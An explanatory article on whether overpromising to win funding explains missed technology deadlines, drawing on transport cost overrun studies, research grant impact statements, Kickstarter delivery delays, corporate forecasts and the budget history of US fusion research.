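# Overpromising to win funding as a cause of missed technology deadlines

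## What overpromising is and how it can be detected

Overpromising means stating a date, cost or benefit more favourable than the evidence supports, whether knowingly or not. People have long complained about it in technologies that need years of outside funding before they work, such as fusion power, the artificial heart, the Space Shuttle and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Anyone seeking that funding has to say roughly when the technology will be ready. Many of these dates have been missed, and scholars disagree about how much of this comes from salesmanship and how much from honest error.

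A congressional hearing in November 1971 shows how difficult it can be to detect overpromising. Officials of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran American nuclear research, told a subcommittee that the country could demonstrate the scientific feasibility of controlled fusion before 1980. Feasibility meant, roughly, a plasma (a gas so hot that its atoms lose their electrons) that gives back as much energy as it takes to make. According to a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the officials made this conditional on "appropriate increases in funds and no major scientific roadblocks". Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, traced a later increase over the requested budget to that testimony. Congress appropriated slightly less than the request for fiscal 1973, but $56.8 million against a request of $47.5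 million for fiscal 1974. Feasibility was not demonstrated by 1980, and two decades later the largest machines of the leading design had still returned only about 0.6 of the power used to heat the plasma.

### Five explanations for a missed date

The officials may have named 1980 because that date would bring in money. If so, they engaged in strategic misrepresentation, which means knowingly understating time or cost, or overstating benefits, to get a project approved. In *Truth and Lies About Megaprojects*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2007) traced the practice to competition for scarce funds. Funders compare projects on paper, so a promoter who shades the figures beats one who does not, and the projects with the most distorted figures win. *Delusion and Deception*, which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, connects this with what economists call the principal-agent problem. The person promoting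 a project knows more about it than the person paying, and often gains from approval even if the project goes badly.

Optimism bias is the sincere tendency to expect one's own plans to go better than similar plans have gone. Planners picture the steps that lead to success and overlook the many ways a step can fail, so they set dates too early even when they have nothing to sell. In his *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), Flyvbjerg called optimism bias self-deception, in contrast to deliberately deceiving others. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. A scientist whose laboratory will close if nobody believes in a 1980 target date has a strong reason to believe in it too, and may do so sincerely. The need for funding can therefore lead to an earlier date without anybody lying.

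When a funder backs the boldest of many sincere estimates, that estimate will usually be too bold, even if the estimates are accurate on average.

A deadline may also be missed because the funding never came. A conditional forecast holds only if a stated condition is met, such as a given level of funding, so if the money never comes, the forecast remains untested. The clearest case in the fusion record came some years after the hearing. The Department of Energy, which had inherited the program, gave Congress two schedules for a demonstration plant, one by 1995 for $12.1 billion and the other by 2000 for $11.9 billion. Congress wrote the year 2000 into law but then, as Rowberg recounts, did not appropriate the funds.

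The 1971 forecast was much looser because it depended on "appropriate" budget increases, and a forecaster can always say afterwards that the increases were not appropriate. Roy Gould, who then directed the AEC's fusion research, described a modest program that would double a $32 million budget to $64 million by 1975, and a crash program that would reach $143 million in 1974. Congress ended up between the two, with $104.8 million for fiscal 1975. In the account of his talk in Caltech's *Controlling the Thermonuclear Fusion Reaction*, Gould tied no forecast date to either budget, so there is no way to tell whether the condition was met.

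Finally, the work may have turned out harder than any informed person could have known. This explanation is easy to overuse. Nobody can name the particular obstacle in advance, but if earlier projects of the same kind nearly always met some obstacle, a planner who left no room for one was being optimistic. Only a difficulty well outside the range seen in similar projects counts as bad luck. The AEC's second condition, that no major roadblock should appear, kept nearly all such difficulties from proving its forecast wrong, but it also meant that the forecast gave Congress rather little information.

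These explanations overlap. For example, a sincere optimist may win a competition, receive half the money and then run into an instability in the plasma. But the explanations differ on whether the search for money was a cause of the early date. It was under strategic misrepresentation and selection, it may have been under optimism bias, and it was not under technical difficulty.

### How honest estimates produce late projects

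Selection is the least intuitive of the five. Suppose ten teams bid for a job that will take ten years whoever does it. Each team estimates the time honestly, with random errors that are as often too long as too short. Their estimates are 7, 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5, 10.5, 11, 11.5, 12 and 13 years, which average exactly ten. The funder wants the job done soon, so it hires the team that estimated seven years. That team finishes three years late, with a schedule ratio (time taken divided by time promised) of 1.4, and people accuse it of lying even though its estimate was honest.

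The figures are invented, but the size of the effect is typical. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The shortest of ten estimates then averages 6.9 years. The winner escapes being late only if all ten teams happen to err on the long side, which has a chance of one in 1,024. More bidders make it worse:

| Honest teams bidding | Average winning promise for a ten-year job | Schedule ratio at that promise | Chance the winner is late |
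|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 1.0 | 50% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 1.2 | 88% |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 1.4 | 99.9% |
| 30 | 5.9 years | 1.7 | over 99.9% |

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) gives a general proof that selecting projects by forecast favours overestimates, even if the forecasts are unbiased across all proposals. If a higher forecast payoff makes a project more likely to go ahead, the projects that go ahead will have forecasts that exceed their true payoffs on average. A stricter approval threshold increases this gap, so a funder who responds to late projects by accepting only the most impressive proposals will see a larger average shortfall next time. Choosing by forecast is still better than choosing at random, because the selected projects have higher true payoffs on average, but the funder should not take their forecasts at face value.

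Flyvbjerg found that errors in cost and traffic forecasts lean heavily to one side, and reasoned that honest technical mistakes would scatter around zero. That left optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation as explanations, and he thought political pressure on big projects made misrepresentation the more likely one. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed that this reasoning fails, because honest mistakes scatter around zero only before someone chooses among the forecasts. They wrote that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, but that one-sided errors are not part of that evidence.

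The example also suggests that losing bids are worth finding, though archives keep fewer of them. The nine losing teams averaged 10.3 years, close to the truth. If all ten teams had deliberately shortened their estimates, or shared the same overly optimistic assumptions, the losing estimates would have been too short as well. The example assumes that the teams err independently, but people who trained together and read the same results tend to err in the same direction, which shrinks the effect of selection. The AEC also did not have ten rival bidders for one fusion program. The competition there was looser, among the laboratories and between fusion and other hopes for long-term energy, such as solar power and the breeder reactor.

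Selection affects historians as well as funders. Famous broken promises are famous because they were broken, so a collection of them will have a very poor record however accurate forecasts were in general.

### Why a missed date settles so little

Each of the five explanations leads to a missed date, so a miss alone is not enough to tell them apart. A liar will probably miss the date, but in the example above, an honest winner also misses it 999 times in a thousand.

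A forecaster with no rivals and no bias can still be late more often than not if the forecast is the most likely completion date. A ten-year project can easily take twenty years, but it can't finish more than ten years early. Suppose a project has an even chance of taking more or less than ten years, and about a two-thirds chance of taking between 6 and 16.5 (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). The most likely duration is then about 7.8 years, and a forecaster who honestly gives that date will be late about 69 percent of the time.

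Best-case dates are missed even more often, as one would expect. Gould said that fusion could break even by the end of the 1970s "with luck", and that a demonstration power plant would appear in the mid-1990s "at the earliest". Missing those dates does not contradict anything Gould said. It matters a good deal whether committee reports and newspapers include such qualifiers, and they often leave them out.

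### Five tests

Telling the explanations apart requires evidence about the people who gave the date and what they knew. Five questions can help, but none is conclusive alone.

Comparing private estimates with public ones comes closest to a direct test of strategic misrepresentation, because a sincere optimist gives colleagues the same date as a committee. The estimates should come from the same period, since new evidence can change an honest forecast. GAO noted that the AEC soon loosened "before 1980" to some time in the next ten years, based on a detailed study. The agency finished that study after the November hearing, so the change could mean that officials had gone beyond their evidence at the hearing, or that they later learned something and said so. Only drafts and correspondence from before the hearing could settle which.

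Promised dates can legitimately move with budgets, because more money can speed up the work. By February 1973 Robert Hirsch, who had taken over the fusion program, was telling Physics Today that funding would largely determine the time scale, and that spending had to accelerate to hold a date of 1980 to 1982. An honest manager would say that, and so would one bargaining for a bigger budget. It is more suspicious when a date moves closer as the funding request falls due, with no technical news to explain it, or when the budget passes the stated level but the date does not change. A promiser who also says what a smaller budget would achieve, and by when, is somewhat more credible.

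One test is whether people with no stake gave later dates. If informed outsiders agreed with the insiders, the date probably reflected what the field believed, which points to optimism bias or to real difficulty later on. Physics Today, reporting on the 1971 hearing, found a feeling of optimism among almost all the physicists present and many of the subcommittee's members. That is decent evidence of sincerity but weaker evidence that the date was sound, because physicists at a fusion hearing tend to gain money, power or standing if others believe the forecast. Rivals for the same budget gain if others doubt it, so they are no better as judges. Disinterested people, meanwhile, may not know enough. GAO's auditors had no stake in fusion, and they wrote that the scientific and technical factors involved left them unable to evaluate the AEC's choices among outside research proposals.

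Admissions of shading a date are rare and valuable evidence of overpromising. In Flyvbjerg's interviews with British transport planners, one said that planners often know the real costs and stay quiet because high costs hurt the chance of national funding. These interviews carry more weight than any pattern in the overruns, but they show only that the practice exists in British transport planning, not that a particular official in another field did the same. Flyvbjerg's later overview, *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), suggests that any bias is mostly cognitive on small projects that top management ignores and mostly political on big ones with high strategic stakes. Political bias is therefore a reasonable starting guess for a national fusion program or the Space Shuttle, but it should give way to evidence about the case at hand. Admissions also need some discounting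 for motive, since a former insider may have a grievance.

One test for overpromising is whether the promiser lost anything by missing the date. The test has less to do with motive than with how much the date was worth as evidence when it was given. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Such a date, given by someone who gains when others believe it, should move a listener very little even if the speaker is sincere. The fusion record shows fairly clearly that delays went unpunished, at least in the 1970s. When officials told the joint committee in 1974 that a demonstration reactor would slip from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, the committee raised the program's authorization. Two years later they reported a slip to between 2005 and 2010, after the administration had chosen a slower and cheaper plan. The committee called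 the slippage unacceptable, told them to return to the late 1990s, and added more money.

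## Studies of estimates made to win money

A single case like the 1971 fusion hearing rarely shows why someone gave an early date. Several researchers have therefore collected many estimates, from railways, grant applications, Kickstarter campaigns and share sales, and looked for signs that the need for money had distorted them. Most of these studies examined costs or benefits, and only the Kickstarter study measured how late things arrived. The others are still relevant to missed deadlines, because someone asking for money has much the same reason to shorten a schedule as to lower a price. But their percentages can't be applied to schedules, because a field that underestimates costs by a quarter could underestimate time by much more or much less.

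### Cost estimates for 258 transport projects

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002) compared the estimated and final construction costs of 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. The projects were completed between 1927 and 1998 and cost about $90 billion in total. In 86 percent of them, the final cost, adjusted for inflation, was higher than the budget at the time of the decision to build. The average overrun across all the projects was 28 percent.

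Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured overruns from the early budget because they wanted to know how well informed the decision makers were. Promoters often object that early budgets are rough and get better as engineers fill in the design. The early budget is still the right starting point for a study of overpromising, since it is the one that gets a project approved.

The researchers found no significant relation between the size of the overrun and the year of decision for the 111 projects where that year was known, and a test on 246 projects by year of completion gave the same result. They concluded that estimates were no better than they had been 70 years earlier. That conclusion is a little strong, because the overruns varied so much (the standard deviation was 39 percentage points) that a test on 111 projects could have missed a modest improvement.

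### From one-sided errors to lying

The paper became famous for its explanation of these figures, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues reached by elimination. They ruled out honest mistakes because the errors ran mostly in one direction and because estimates had not improved as methods did. Sincere optimism could also produce one-sided errors, but they doubted that a whole profession could fool itself for 70 years. They then considered the people who gain when a project goes ahead, such as contractors, engineers, politicians and cities competing for federal grants. They concluded that strategic misrepresentation, which they were willing to call lying, best explained the pattern, but they did not claim "final proof".

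Each step of the elimination has a problem. Eliasson and Fosgerau's objection about selection applies to the first, because all 258 projects had won approval. A little selection is enough to reproduce the main figures. Suppose three teams honestly price the same job, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and a standard deviation of about 27 percent, and the government takes the cheapest. The price will be too low seven times in eight, and the average overrun will be 28 percent. The number of teams and the size of their errors were chosen to fit the two findings, so the example is no evidence that selection produced the real overruns, which were also more spread out than it predicts. But it does mean that the 86 percent and 28 percent figures cannot rule out honest estimates.

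The paper's own appendix weakens the argument about learning. Flyvbjerg and colleagues explained there that public accounting rarely tracks what a project ends up costing, that reconstructing the total often takes long archival work, and that owners may withhold embarrassing figures. They found data for 343 projects and had to discard 85 of them. An estimator whose railway opens 12 years later, under other managers and with no reliable final account, may never find out that the estimate was wrong, and so may not learn from it.

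The researchers also wrote that optimism calculated on the basis of incentives is deliberate deception. That is true only if someone makes such a calculation, and many planners may sincerely believe the figures that suit them.

### Does competition for money make estimates worse?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues briefly suggested a more promising test. American states receive most of their highway money by formula, so a state transport department gains little from a low cost estimate and would presumably want an accurate one to divide up its budget. Large rail, bridge and tunnel projects more often have to win a vote or a discretionary grant. If seeking funding lowers estimates, rail projects should have larger cost overruns than roads, and they do.

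| Project type | Europe | North America | Elsewhere | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 34% (23) | 41% (19) | 65% (16) | 45% (58) |
| Bridges and tunnels | 43% (15) | 26% (18) | none | 34% (33) |
| Roads | 22% (143) | 8% (24) | none | 20% (167) |

*Average cost overrun, with the number of projects in brackets.*

The gap between rail and roads is widest in North America, where the formula applies. However, the 8 percent figure for North American roads rests on only 24 very uneven projects, and the difference from European roads is not statistically significant. Railways and tunnels are also harder to build than roads, which could explain the whole pattern. The researchers called their idea speculation and asked for more research on it.

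Even a clean version of this test would not show who lied, because a contest for grants also selects honest estimates that happen to be low. The test would still be useful, because the search for funding produced the low figure in either case, and whether anyone lied hardly matters for predicting the final cost.

### What planners told interviewers

Interviews are the only direct evidence of intent in this research. In the 1980s Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on urban rail proposals. *Five things you should know about cost overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) recounts that one planner admitted repeatedly raising the passenger forecast and lowering the cost estimate to satisfy a local politician who wanted to win a federal grant. When the line opened with fewer passengers and higher costs than forecast,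 the politician told the press that the staff had made a big mistake. Others told Wachs that they had to "cook" forecasts until the numbers suited their superiors.

Unlike the cost statistics, the planner's story describes someone who knew the better figure and gave a worse one to win a grant. Wachs thought such abuse was "nearly universal", but the interviews covered a small number of American rail projects, and Wachs acknowledged that most of the evidence was circumstantial. Some forecasters also told Wachs that they deliberately set estimates too low to save public money rather than to win funds, on the theory that contractors spend whatever the budget allows.

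The 2018 paper presents Flyvbjerg's interviews with British planners as a replication. It is useful because the interviews took place in a different country more than a decade later, but it is not entirely independent. Wachs supervised Flyvbjerg's doctoral work, as the paper discloses, and Flyvbjerg went into the interviews with a well-known view of what planners do. The two sets of interviews establish that some planners lie to get projects funded, but not whether one in twenty do or most do.

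### The attack of 2018 and the reply

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, attacked nearly every part of the 2002 paper. They argued that its sample did not represent transport projects, and that measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build, rather than from the contract price, made them look too large. They blamed overruns mainly on changes of scope and the complexity of big projects, and called the choice between error and lie a false dichotomy. They likened the paper's conclusions to fake news.

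Flyvbjerg and 13 co-authors replied in the same journal, also harshly, and clearly had the stronger case on the numbers. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had cited five studies of American highways as larger and more reliable. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, three of the five did not yet exist when Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl wrote the 2002 paper, and all five covered small projects, with average costs of a few million dollars at most, against $349 million in their own work. Two had deliberately sampled projects with overruns. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui had also mistaken one study's pool of 817 projects for its sample of 106. Most awkwardly, an earlier study that Love had co-written found overruns in 95 percent of 58 Australian projects, even when measured from the contract price.

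The critics also quoted the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which had found that most Australian projects come in close to their announced costs. Its report, *Cost overruns in Australian Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Terrill, Coates and Danks, 2016), used two sets of data. Of the 51 projects its researchers studied by hand, 65 percent ran over, by an average of 52 percent. In a consultancy's database of 542 projects, only 34 percent did, by an average of 24 percent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that the institute had removed 56 extreme cases from the database and had assumed that the 68 percent of projects without early cost data had no early overrun. Those choices lower the figures. But some of the difference is real, because the Australians mainly measured from after the main contracts were awarded, when much of the cost growth has often already happened. Similarly,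 a project can keep to its contract schedule and still be years behind the date that got it approved.

The reply was less convincing about the sample. Flyvbjerg and colleagues noted that they had said in 2002 that it was probably not representative, and they argued that the bias favoured their critics, because managers of badly run projects tend to hide their figures. This is plausible, but the 2002 sample also took cases from earlier publications, including Hall's 1980 book *Great Planning Disasters*, which was unlikely to cover many projects that finished on budget. The later samples of 806 and 2,062 projects gave similar results, but they contain the original 258 and come from overlapping teams.

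The two sides disagreed less about causes than their language suggests. The critics blamed changes of scope. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed that scope changes happen, but asked why planners, who know this, leave them out of the budget every time. That question doesn't settle every case. During work on the Blue Line, a Los Angeles light railway, the city added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences, so part of the extra cost bought a better railway than the one in the estimate. In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl explained such cases less charitably, saying that promoters leave out safety features at first to improve the project's chances of survival, then add them gradually. Both surely happen, but nobody has sorted the 258 projects into the two kinds.

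The false-dichotomy charge was right about the 2002 paper, which has "Error or Lie?" in its title and rejected optimism as a primary cause. The reply defends a milder position, that delusion and deception are complementary causes. Flyvbjerg had already taken that position by 2009, in *Delusion and Deception*. But the reply also repeats the old argument that honest errors would scatter at random, five years after Eliasson and Fosgerau had shown that they would not.

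Despite the dispute, it is well established that large transport projects usually cost more than the estimate that got them approved. A promoter's estimate therefore needs to be corrected, for example by reference class forecasting, which starts from the results of similar past projects. One-sided errors do not by themselves show that planners lied. The interviews do support the claim that some planners lie to win funding, but how often they do it is still unknown.

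### Academics who admitted inflating their grant applications

Some academics, like some transport planners, have admitted overpromising to win funding. Research councils in Britain and Australia used to require applicants to describe the future "impact" of their work, meaning its benefits outside universities. In *Impact sensationalism*, Chubb and Watermeyer (2016) summarised what academics in both countries said about writing these statements. Chubb interviewed 50 academics, according to the University of York (2016).

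Many of the academics described embellishing their statements to get money. A British professor, asked about one such claim, answered, "Would I believe it? No, would it help me get the money – yes." An Australian professor said that academics who refused to bend the truth would get into trouble with their heads of department. Several thought it was foolish to ask where basic research will lead, because nobody can say in advance.

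These interviews come closer to proof of misrepresentation than anything in the cost statistics, because the interviewees say outright that they did not believe what they wrote. But Chubb and Watermeyer did not report how many interviewees admitted this, and nobody compared the promised benefits with what the research later produced, so the size of the exaggeration is unknown. Some of the interviewees also plainly resented the policy, which gave them a reason to describe it as forcing people to lie.

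Not everyone agreed that it was lying. An Australian lecturer called it imagination, a good story about how the work might fit into a bigger picture. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, said that most proposals were accurate, a few went too far, and expert reviewers could tell the difference. But Byrne had a policy to defend, and if applicants can't tell which basic research will pay off, reviewers probably can't either.

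The British rules allowed applicants to explain that their research had no route to impact. The interviews suggest that few people trusted this option, although academics who had assessed grants disagreed about whether impact statements affected the decision at all. Watermeyer (2020) noted in *Impact 'agenda' or impact 'phantom'?* that UKRI, which oversees the British research councils, was then planning to drop the statements from grant applications.

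Impact statements concern benefits, but the case is also a useful warning about dates. A funder that insists on a forecast nobody can make will still receive one, and it may reflect the requirements of the application form more than the applicant's beliefs. Congressional committees that ask for the year a fusion plant will work may receive the same kind of forecast. A date that an advocate volunteers is slightly more informative than one given because it was required.

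### Late deliveries on Kickstarter

Kickstarter is a website where the public pays for products that do not exist yet, and each campaign gives an estimated delivery date. In *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (2014), Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School analysed more than 48,500 campaigns and checked whether the successful ones in design and technology had delivered their goods. Very few founders had simply taken the money, but more than three quarters delivered late.

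Crowdfunding data measure missed delivery dates given by people asking for money, which the transport studies do not. But these data are weak evidence of motive. Most founders are small operators making a product for the first time, and Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl thought sincere optimism a credible explanation for people producing their first or second estimate. Selection could also contribute, because backers choose among campaigns and may favor those with early delivery dates.

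Mollick also found that delays grew with the amount a campaign raised and with how far it exceeded its goal, although advocates of big technologies usually say that more money would bring the date closer. A founder who planned to make 500 gadgets by hand and suddenly owes people 10,000 needs a factory and suppliers, which means a much longer wait, but may have given an honest date for the smaller job. The finding also fits a cynical explanation, that the most overhyped campaigns raise the most, and the delivery dates alone can't distinguish between the two.

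### Companies about to sell shares

Company managers are a good group to study because they publish many forecasts, investors soon learn whether the forecasts were right, and the managers' financial interests are often on record. Managers can also get into legal trouble for misleading people.

Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl gave the example of Eurotunnel, which sold shares in 1987 to pay for the tunnel under the English Channel. Its prospectus said that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. The *Economist* observed that anyone who took the prospectus figure for an average outcome had in effect been deceived, because it was the best case. This does not show whether the directors knew it was the best case.

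Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, compared firms that were about to issue new shares with similar firms that were not. Starting about six months before the sale, the issuing firms published much more about themselves, especially where they had the most freedom over what to say. The increase tended to be largest when existing shareholders were also selling. The share prices of firms that sharply increased what they published rose before the sale was announced, fell more than other issuers' prices at the announcement, and continued to lag afterwards. Lang and Lundholm took this as a sign that the firms had hyped the stock.

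The timing is suggestive, and so is the presence of sellers, since someone who fully believes the good news has less reason to sell. But the study concerns the amount of publicity, and an increase in publicity is not a false forecast. Forward-looking statements did not become more common before the sales, apparently because American securities law discourages them at that point. Firms instead promoted themselves in ways that carried less legal risk. Officials who give Congress a date for a reactor face no such law.

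Jonathan Rogers and Phillip Stocken (2005), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, came closest to separating deliberate bias from honest error. They tested whether managers' forecasts of their own companies' earnings erred in the direction that served the managers, given circumstances such as their trading in the company's shares, the risk of a lawsuit and financial distress. They also measured how hard it was for investors to judge whether a forecast was truthful, and found that managers slanted their forecasts towards their own interests more when it was harder.

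Ordinary optimism has no obvious reason to follow that pattern. It should make managers too hopeful whether or not anybody can check their forecasts, whereas someone who is deliberately distorting a figure will take more care when the risk of discovery is high. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies that are hardest for investors to judge may also be hardest for their own managers to judge, and uncertainty makes wishful thinking easier. But the pattern is better evidence of deliberate distortion than the direction of the errors alone, and it doesn't depend on anyone confessing. Earnings forecasts typically come due within a year or so, which makes even the least transparent of them far easier to check than a date for a fusion plant two decades away.

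## Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The United States government has funded fusion research since 1951, and Congress has been given dates by which fusion power would work since at least 1967. This record is unusually useful for studying overpromising because the same funder heard the forecasts for decades and the budgets are public. It also offers the best test of the claim that deadlines were missed because the money never came, since a federal agency once estimated in advance what meeting each date would cost.

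### Dates and budgets, 1967 to 1996

In 1967 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy expected scientists to demonstrate the feasibility of fusion within 10 or 11 years, which matched the Atomic Energy Commission's target. According to Rowberg, the committee approved a plan to double the fusion budget between fiscal 1968 and 1973, then withdrew its approval because federal money was tight. The budget grew by only about 15 percent after inflation.

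House appropriators had complained for two years in a row about the fusion program's slow pace before officials named 1980 as a target at the November 1971 hearing. Soviet scientists had recently reported good results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber for holding plasma. Congress, which funded the program, was pressing for earlier targets, and the 1980 date was partly a response to that pressure. Appropriations then rose from $33.2 million in fiscal 1972 to $312.4 million in fiscal 1977, about six and a half times as much after inflation.

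| Year | Forecast by officials or their advisers | Budgets that followed (requested, then appropriated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Feasibility in 10 to 11 years | 1968: $28.0m, $26.0m |
| 1971 | Feasibility by 1980 | 1973: $40.6m, $39.7m; 1974: $47.5m, $56.8m |
| 1974 | Demonstration reactor in the late 1990s | 1975: $101.8m, $104.8m |
| 1976 | Demonstration reactor in 2005 to 2010 | 1977: $289.7m, $312.4m |
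| 1979 | Demonstration reactor in 1995 or 2000, depending on the budget | 1981: $396.0m, $394.1m |
| 1984 | Practical fusion power in 40 to 50 years | 1985: $483.1m, $440.1m |
| 1990 | Demonstration reactor in 2025 | 1991: $325.3m, $275.3m |

*Budgets are for fiscal years, in dollars of the time.*

The delays that officials announced in 1974 and 1976 do not look like attempts to win funding, though Congress responded with extra money. The reactor date moved forward again in 1979 without any new discovery. A House committee had asked the Department of Energy for schedules that would put a plant on line in 1995 and in 2000, and the department estimated the cost of each.

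In 1984, House appropriators were concerned to hear that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years off, and they recommended $64 million less than the department wanted for the following year. This was the first time a distant date coincided with a loss of money. Rowberg thinks the realization that a commercial plant was decades away marked a turning point in how Congress treated the program. But oil prices had also fallen, and Congress was worried about spending. In the 1970s, when energy was scarce, the date could slip by a decade without harming the budget, so the fear of shortages probably mattered more to Congress than the date did. An official who lived through the cuts of the 1980s could still have concluded that candor about dates had lost the program money.

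The largest cut came in fiscal 1996. The text of Rowberg's report gives the cut as 40 percent, but the report's figures show a drop of about a third, from $372.6 million to $244.1 million. Congress told the department to concentrate on the science, and the department gave up its 2025 target. By January 2000 it had no target date for commercial fusion.

### The 1976 plan and its five budgets

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration took over the AEC's research in 1975. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) estimated what it would cost to develop fusion power by different dates. The planners expected others to decide how badly the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, so they prepared five possible programs, called Logics, each for a different level of need and spending.

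| Logic | Approach | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from fiscal 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research at an arbitrary, level budget | Perhaps never | No total given |
| II | Budget grows, but new projects wait for money | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | Projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Many problems tackled in parallel | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
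| V | All reasonable requests met at once | Around 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic III, the reference case, aimed for a demonstration reactor in 1998, meaning a power station that industry could readily scale up into commercial ones. It would cost roughly $15 billion, close to the totals for Logic II and Logic IV. Logic IV was the faster of those two and the cheapest program of all. A faster program could cost less in total because laboratories cost money every year they stay open. Operations alone came to $10.1 billion under Logic II, the slowest of the four programs with a total, and $8.3 billion under Logic IV. Faster programs did need more money in a given year. For fiscal 1982, Logic III required $755 million and Logic II $403 million. But a legislator looking at the totals could easily have concluded that speed was free.

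The reference schedule covered four machines. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, already approved, would start in mid-1981. In 1979 the managers would rate progress in physics and in engineering as good, fair or poor. If both were fair, work would begin that year on a larger machine to test ignition, the point at which the plasma's own fusion reactions keep it hot. That machine would be finished in 1985, and work would then start on an experimental reactor that produced net electricity. The experimental reactor would be finished in 1991 and the demonstration reactor in 1998.

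The planners also estimated that good results in 1979 would bring the reactor forward to 1995, and that in a pessimistic case an extra experiment would delay it to 2005. If the physics was poor, the managers would reassess everything in 1982, and the planners gave no reactor date for that case. They wrote that a faster program could increase the risk, or a bigger budget could reduce it, and that they could not work out the net effect in general.

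This forecast was conditional on a stated budget, which did not arrive. It was far better than the AEC's 1971 promise because anyone could check later whether the condition had been met.

| Fiscal year | Logic II | Logic III | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $303m | $410m | $325m |
| 1982 | $403m | $755m | $322m |
| 1986 | $506m | $794m | $231m |
| 1990 | $613m | $746m | $173m |

*All in 1978 dollars; the last column converts Rowberg's figures using the inflation adjustment in the same report.*

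Spending in fiscal 1978 and 1979 was slightly above the level in Logic II, the program for a reactor early in the 21st century. After that, the plan called for rising budgets, but actual funding stayed flat and then fell. Between fiscal 1978 and 1998, the fusion program received about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29 percent of what Logic III required.

The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 set deadlines of 1990 for an engineering test machine and 2000 for a demonstration reactor. The Department of Energy estimated that a plant by 2000 would cost $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars, with annual spending peaking at $700 million. Converted to 1978 dollars, and with three years of earlier spending added, that is about $10 billion, roughly a third less than the $15.5 billion that planners had estimated three years before for a plant by 1998. The estimate may have fallen because the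 program was leaner, with fewer rival designs, or because officials wanted to show Congress a figure it might accept. The budget record alone can't separate the two explanations. The program received only about $5 billion in 1981 dollars over the 20 years.

### Would the money have kept the dates?

Defenders of the fusion program argue that the reactor forecasts cannot be called wrong, because they were conditional and the condition was not met. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, set out the history behind this argument. Dean was an interested party, having chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan and, by 2004, running Fusion Power Associates, which promotes fusion, but the budget figures support the account. According to Dean, President Carter signed the 1980 act, with its "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, just as the energy crisis was ending, and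 the United States never built the major machine that was to follow TFTR.

Fusion entrepreneurs still make this argument. Carlos Romero Talamás, who heads the start-up Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo in May 2026 that inadequate funding had crippled fusion (*Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?*). He added that many researchers left for other fields when funding was short and never came back, so the field lost practical experience as well as time.

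The argument is right about the amount of money but less clearly right about who withheld it. Between fiscal 1977 and 1984, Congress appropriated $3.13 billion for fusion, slightly more than the $3.06 billion requested. The administrations of the time never requested funding for Logic III. Rowberg thinks the high annual cost was probably why the agencies did not pursue the faster schedules. For much of the period, then, the executive branch chose a slower program while Congress kept writing the faster date into its reports and later into law.

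The forecast of a reactor by 1998 or 2000 is untested because the work was largely unfunded. But a shortage of funds is a weak excuse for missing the 1980 feasibility date. Budgets grew several-fold after 1971 and exceeded the request in several years, and the program spent about $13.6 billion in 2000 dollars between fiscal 1973 and 2000 without reaching break-even.

TFTR is the closest thing to a direct test of the 1976 plan, because Congress paid for it. In their reports, the committees expected it to give the first major demonstration of break-even. Rowberg writes that Congress then noted several dates for that demonstration, but the experiments were pushed further into the future. By the mid-1990s, TFTR and its European counterpart, the Joint European Torus (JET), had produced more than ten million watts of fusion power, a great advance on the 1970s. But TFTR still had not broken even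 when Congress shut it down in 1997. Shrinking budgets after 1984 may explain part of the delay, though TFTR should have been running for three years by then.

Laser fusion, in which lasers compress a tiny fuel pellet, is a second test case. The American program was funded through the nuclear weapons budget, far more generously than tokamaks were through the energy budget. Dean wrote in 2004 that the multi-billion-dollar National Ignition Facility, then under construction in California, was meant to ignite a pellet around 2010. It succeeded in December 2022. Measured from 2004, ignition took eighteen years instead of the expected six or so, a schedule ratio of 3. One machine built mainly for weapons research is weak evidence for a general rule, but it was well funded and still missed its target date by more than a decade.

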